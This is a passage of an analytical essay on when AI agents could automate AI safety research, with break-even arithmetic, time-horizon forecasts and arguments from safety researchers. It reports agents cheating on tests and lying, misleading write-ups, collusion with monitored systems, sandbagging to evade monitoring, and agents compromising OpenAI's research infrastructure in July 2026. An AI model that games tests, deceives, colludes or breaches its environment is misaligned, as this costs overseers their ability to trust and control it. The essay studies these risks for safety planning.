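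A missed failure saves no time, since someone still has to redo the task, and it wastes any work built on the error. The average saving of 33 minutes disappears once each missed failure wastes about ten hours of later work. Suppose the agent's counting program in the refusal project has a bug, and the team spends two weeks, or 80 hours, on experiments that use the program before anyone finds it. If every missed failure wasted that much time, the researcher would lose almost four hours per task, on average, by using the agent.

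People also make mistakes that nobody notices, so only the agent's additional ones reduce the time it saves. If a person would leave an unnoticed error in 2 percent of tasks, the agent would still save time as long as each of its unnoticed failures wasted less than about 16 hours.

If another 20 minutes of checking halves the number of missed failures, it is worthwhile whenever a missed failure would waste more than about 12 hours. A researcher can therefore check a plot for a group meeting briefly but should spend much longer on a result that others will build on. If a company relies on the result to decide whether a model is safe to release, a missed failure could do far more harm than wasting working hours.

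### Extrapolating to a month of work

Many safety projects take weeks, so a natural question is when agents could complete a task that takes a person a month. If time horizons keep doubling at a constant pace,

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. From a horizon of 16 hours, reaching it takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or 3.4, doublings. The table uses METR's latest doubling time and the one from its original paper, with three possible starting points:

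| Present 50% horizon | Where the figure comes from | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | GPT-6 Astra on METR's newest tasks | 7 months | 14 months |
| 16 hours | The longest horizon METR considers reliable with its older tasks | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3 hours | Slightly above the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's success rates | 21 months | 41 months |

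Counting from December 2026, the dates run from summer 2027 to spring 2030. The starting point affects these dates about as much as the doubling time does, and it depends on the kind of task. A well-specified engineering job with automatic scoring belongs in the top row, while a vague request involving a company's own code belongs nearer the bottom.

The faster doubling time describes recent models better but depends more on estimates of how long tasks take humans. OpenAI's own tasks suggest a doubling time between the two, about five months.

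The doubling time may also change. Starting from 3.6 months, agents would get from 3 hours to a month in 21 months if the doubling time stayed constant, 16 if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, and 27 if each took 10 percent more. The effect is much larger over longer extrapolations. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that in one well-known forecasting model, a single setting that controls whether doublings speed up can move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

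People also disagree about how long a time horizon agents would need. A two-week project like the refusal project takes only 80 hours, and using that as the target would make every date in the table's left-hand column of months about four months earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered one target for fully automated coding from an 80% horizon of three years to one year. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that change alone makes the date almost six months earlier.

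A team that cannot check everything would want a success rate above 50%. On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is probably 7 to 10 hours, so at the faster pace agents would reach an 80% horizon of one month in about spring 2028. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought it unlikely that they would reach it by the start of 2028. The 80% horizon calculated from OpenAI's rates is 16 minutes. At the same pace it would take 33 months to reach one month, and it barely grew between March and October.

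### The case for using supervised agents now

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks safety teams should already be building their work around agents. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (Hobbhahn, 2025) distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. Hobbhahn believes current AI can automate many safety pipelines, but is much more sceptical about research automation.

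One of Hobbhahn's pipelines builds safety tests. AI already writes simple test questions, and the next step is for it to build complex environments in which a model might misbehave. Later, agents would maintain a huge collection of these environments while people decide which dangers to test for. Agents would choose the dangers themselves only in the last step. The results so far fit this order, since agents have done much better at building tests for a behaviour that researchers named than at choosing what to measure.

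Hobbhahn also wants each new model to make the next one safer. For example, before a new model arrives, a team could prepare tests for whether it would collude with a system it is supposed to monitor and whether it deliberately underperforms on evaluations. If the model passed, the team could immediately use it as a monitor. Without the tests, the team might spend months deciding whether to trust the model, and by then a more capable one would need monitoring.

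Hobbhahn expects agents to progress from well-scoped research projects of 30 minutes to ones of four hours, then to vaguer projects of a day or more, and finally to projects of several months. Over the same stages, their ideas would improve from mostly useless to as good as a top researcher's. Current agents don't fit this sequence well, because the length of the tasks they can do has grown faster than the quality of their ideas. They can complete clean tasks that take a person a week, but in InnovationEval they found no training method comparable to the published one.

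In the meantime, Hobbhahn suggests that researchers write detailed proposals for agents to carry out later and develop measures of success that are hard to game. If agents produce thousands of proposals, people will have little time to understand each one before choosing. The unforeseen cheating in the weak-to-strong experiment supports the suggestion to develop better measures.

Jan Leike has argued for a more ambitious plan since at least 2023, when he was co-leading a new alignment team at OpenAI. The plan, described in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), is to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then have it work out how to align superintelligence. A key part of the plan was aligning the automated researcher itself. OpenAI committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work.

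Leike, who now works at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning worried Leike, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests and o3 often lied. In Leike's view, people could leave the work of aligning a superintelligence to many copies of a model just capable enough to do research, if they could trust that model. Ten thousand copies, each as productive as one researcher, would do 2,500 researcher-years of work in three months, provided they could divide the work and had enough chips for their experiments.

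### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Information. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first of these goals by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

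This definition does not include a success rate. Extending the trend in OpenAI's October figures from tasks of several hours to 24 hours, or three working days, gives an unassisted success rate of about 17 percent. An agent with that success rate could still be a useful intern, because by the break-even formula the researcher would save time whenever specifying and checking a three-day task took less than about four hours. People also expect to help interns. But the title might lead readers to imagine someone who usually finishes a three-day task alone, which OpenAI's figures do not support.

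Fortune describes the automated researcher as able to set its own research questions. March 2028 is about 16 months after November 2026, which allows 4.4 doublings at METR's latest pace, or a 22-fold increase. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would grow to about five working months, but its 2.2-hour horizon on researchers' own tasks would reach only 48 hours, a little over a working week. If the doubling time were five months, the horizon on researchers' own tasks would reach about 20 hours.

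Even an agent with a five-month horizon might not be able to choose good research questions. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents at OpenAI produced, so there is little evidence yet about how well they would do it. Agents that never reach this milestone could still help safety teams a great deal, as long as people kept choosing the questions.

### Work that is hard to judge

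Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much depends on how well people can evaluate an agent's work. Research that aims to raise a number, such as the speed of a training script, is the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary experimental science is harder, but people can repeat an experiment or test a prediction. Conceptual research is the hardest because people can do little except judge whether the argument seems right. In the refusal project, finding out whether refusal training caused the extra refusals is experimental science, while deciding what a chatbot ought to refuse is largely conceptual.

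The alignment researcher John Wentworth worries that even without trying to deceive anyone, a model could produce a plausible alignment method with a flaw that the model's human supervisors can't see. If they rely on the method to align a much more capable system, they may discover the flaw too late to correct it.

Agents that are cheap to run could make this worse by producing more work than people can judge well. Suppose agents propose 1,000 methods for aligning advanced AI, of which 10 would work. Reviewers accept 90 percent of the working methods and wrongly accept 10 percent of the others. They would accept 9 good methods and 99 bad ones, so an accepted method would have an 8 percent chance of working. Another 1,000 such proposals would not change that chance. If better tests cut wrongful acceptances to 1 percent, the chance would rise to 48 percent.

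Leike (2026) accepts much of this, writing in an April 2026 post that most alignment research is not very crisp and that evaluating it takes research taste. For that reason, Anthropic had its agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether research on that problem will succeed in time. The best method did much worse on code than on maths, which is a reason for doubt.

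Some commenters on Hobbhahn's post objected that people can't safely outsource the parts of research that are hard to check. One warned that automating experiments without the theory behind them could set off rapid self-improvement before anyone had a framework likely to work for superintelligence. These objections are serious if agents are to do all alignment research, but weaker if they build tests or repair known faults, because people can check much of that work against data the agents haven't seen.

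The existing measurements mostly support Carlsmith's concern. Models do worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, and the misleading write-ups in InnovationEval were hard to catch. However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mentions a preliminary study in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. That study used verifiable tasks, so it may be weak evidence about questions whose answers nobody can check.

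### Systems capable enough to help may be dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that an AI able to work out how to align superintelligence would already be dangerous. It would have to reason well about how minds work, find plans that people had missed and predict how a more capable system would behave. An AI with those abilities could also deceive its supervisors. If it had the wrong goals, they could not safely rely on its alignment research, because they couldn't check that research themselves.

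AI might also not stay at human level for long. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI essay that Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AI progress will not stop there. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one to the strongest. If AI research went the same way, Leike's human-level AI researchers would have about a year before much more capable systems replaced them.

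Go may be a poor guide to alignment research, since a program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. Alignment experiments take longer and have no such clear result. AI research also requires many different skills, and current agents are far ahead of people at some and behind at others. An agent might therefore help a great deal with experiments while being unable to plan a takeover. Uneven skills could also make an agent dangerous before it is a good researcher.

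Something like this happened at OpenAI in July 2026. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to train its models, then restored it with significant restrictions. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In early August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities and limited the model to more secure research environments. These agents still failed or needed help on more than half of researchers' tasks of two to four hours. But OpenAI noticed and contained the problem, so the episode doesn't show that agents capable of useful work are too dangerous to use.

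Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for an AI that solves the whole alignment problem and much weaker for one that repairs ten known faults in a small model. It also seems consistent with what Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has joined its board, said in a personal capacity in November. He doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AI systems find a solution while AI progress is accelerating rapidly. People would then have to rely most on AI's alignment research just when the systems were becoming hardest to supervise.

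No existing experiment tests Yudkowsky's claim directly. Evaluators could get some evidence by measuring, for example, how well each new model does safety research and how well it evades monitoring. If models became much better at the research while monitors still caught nearly all their attempts to misbehave, Leike's plan would look more workable. This evidence would be limited, because a model that was good at hiding its abilities could deliberately do badly on the monitoring test.

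### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of automated AI research vary partly because they use different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February 2026 | AI automates 99 percent of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
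| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20 percent chance before 2029 |
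| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

In August the AI Futures Project was also forecasting the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. One method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* subtracts 1 from the speed-up that AI gives programmers, to leave only the gain, and assumes that this gain grows exponentially. The forecast is sensitive to three estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, put the current speed-up at 2 times, the doubling time of the gain at five months and the speed-up needed at 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

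Kokotajlo treats 1.04, a figure from METR's second developer trial, as roughly the lowest plausible speed-up. From that starting point, the gain would have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or almost four years, and moves the date to 2030. The forecast depends heavily on this starting speed-up, which nobody has measured well for the newest agents.

The group's forecasts changed sharply after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's figures imply. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development substantially:

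| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

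The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them rely on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from a single gain in reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, several of these dates would become later at once. The earliest date is also the least robust. Lifland and colleagues got it from a part of their model's range that had a very low prior probability, which suggests an error in the model. They agree, but have not settled on what the error was. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later.

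Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel attributes a change of mind partly to AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to verify. A follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no such progress. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and cannot automate all office work, but Patel's forecast assumes that AI research can be automated first. The implications for safety research depend heavily on whether its hard-to-check parts resemble mathematics or office work.

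Erdil's forecasts also look less sceptical when read together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil also sees a one-in-five chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above one half. They agree that the difference is not huge and that either probability is high enough to require a plan.

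None of these milestones is a direct forecast of useful safety research. Agents may already save researchers time on tasks that are quick to check, according to the break-even calculation. A Superhuman AI Researcher would be able to run safety experiments well, but people might still not be able to tell whether its conclusions were right. Lifland and colleagues think companies are unprepared to align such a system, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

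### Whether safety research would be automated at the same time

Capability and safety research need much of the same engineering, so an agent that gets better at running experiments helps both. Some safety work could be automated earlier. Hobbhahn thinks specialised systems for building safety tests might arrive at least one model generation before systems that can automate AI research in general, because building tests is a narrower skill. Improving monitors may need little new insight, since agents can make progress by trying different prompts, training data and combinations of models.

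Other areas are likely to lag. Hobbhahn expects that many projects on supervising more capable systems, or on building deliberately flawed models to study, will be harder to automate than a typical capabilities project. Researchers in these areas often need an idea before they can run a useful experiment.

Suppose agents do the checkable part of research ten times as fast, and that this part makes up 80 percent of capability research but only 50 percent of safety research. The earlier bottleneck formula then gives a speedup of 3.6 times for capability research and 1.8 times for safety research. If a dangerous new capability and the safety method it requires were each three years away at the old pace, the capability would arrive in about 10 months and the safety method in about 20. The shares are invented, but capability research would speed up more than safety research whenever its checkable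 share is larger.

Adding researchers could close much of that gap. If the safety team doubled the number of researchers on the half of the work that agents can't do, and those researchers could divide it evenly, the method would be ready in about 11 months. Adding agents would help much less, because even if the automated half took no time, the original team would still need 18 months for the rest.

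Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that hard-to-check work also slows capability research and other sciences. Companies that want to automate these fields will have strong commercial reasons to find better ways to evaluate AI's work, and safety researchers could use the same methods. But Carlsmith also warns that the methods might arrive too late, after AI capabilities have begun to improve very rapidly, and that mistakes in other fields may matter less than mistakes in safety research.

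The balance also depends on how companies use their chips. Hobbhahn proposes giving safety teams access to new models before anyone uses them to advance capabilities. In the week after OpenAI restricted research on Astra in August, the computing power it assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent, but OpenAI calculates that increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that reduction. OpenAI did not say how much of the increase went to safety experiments.
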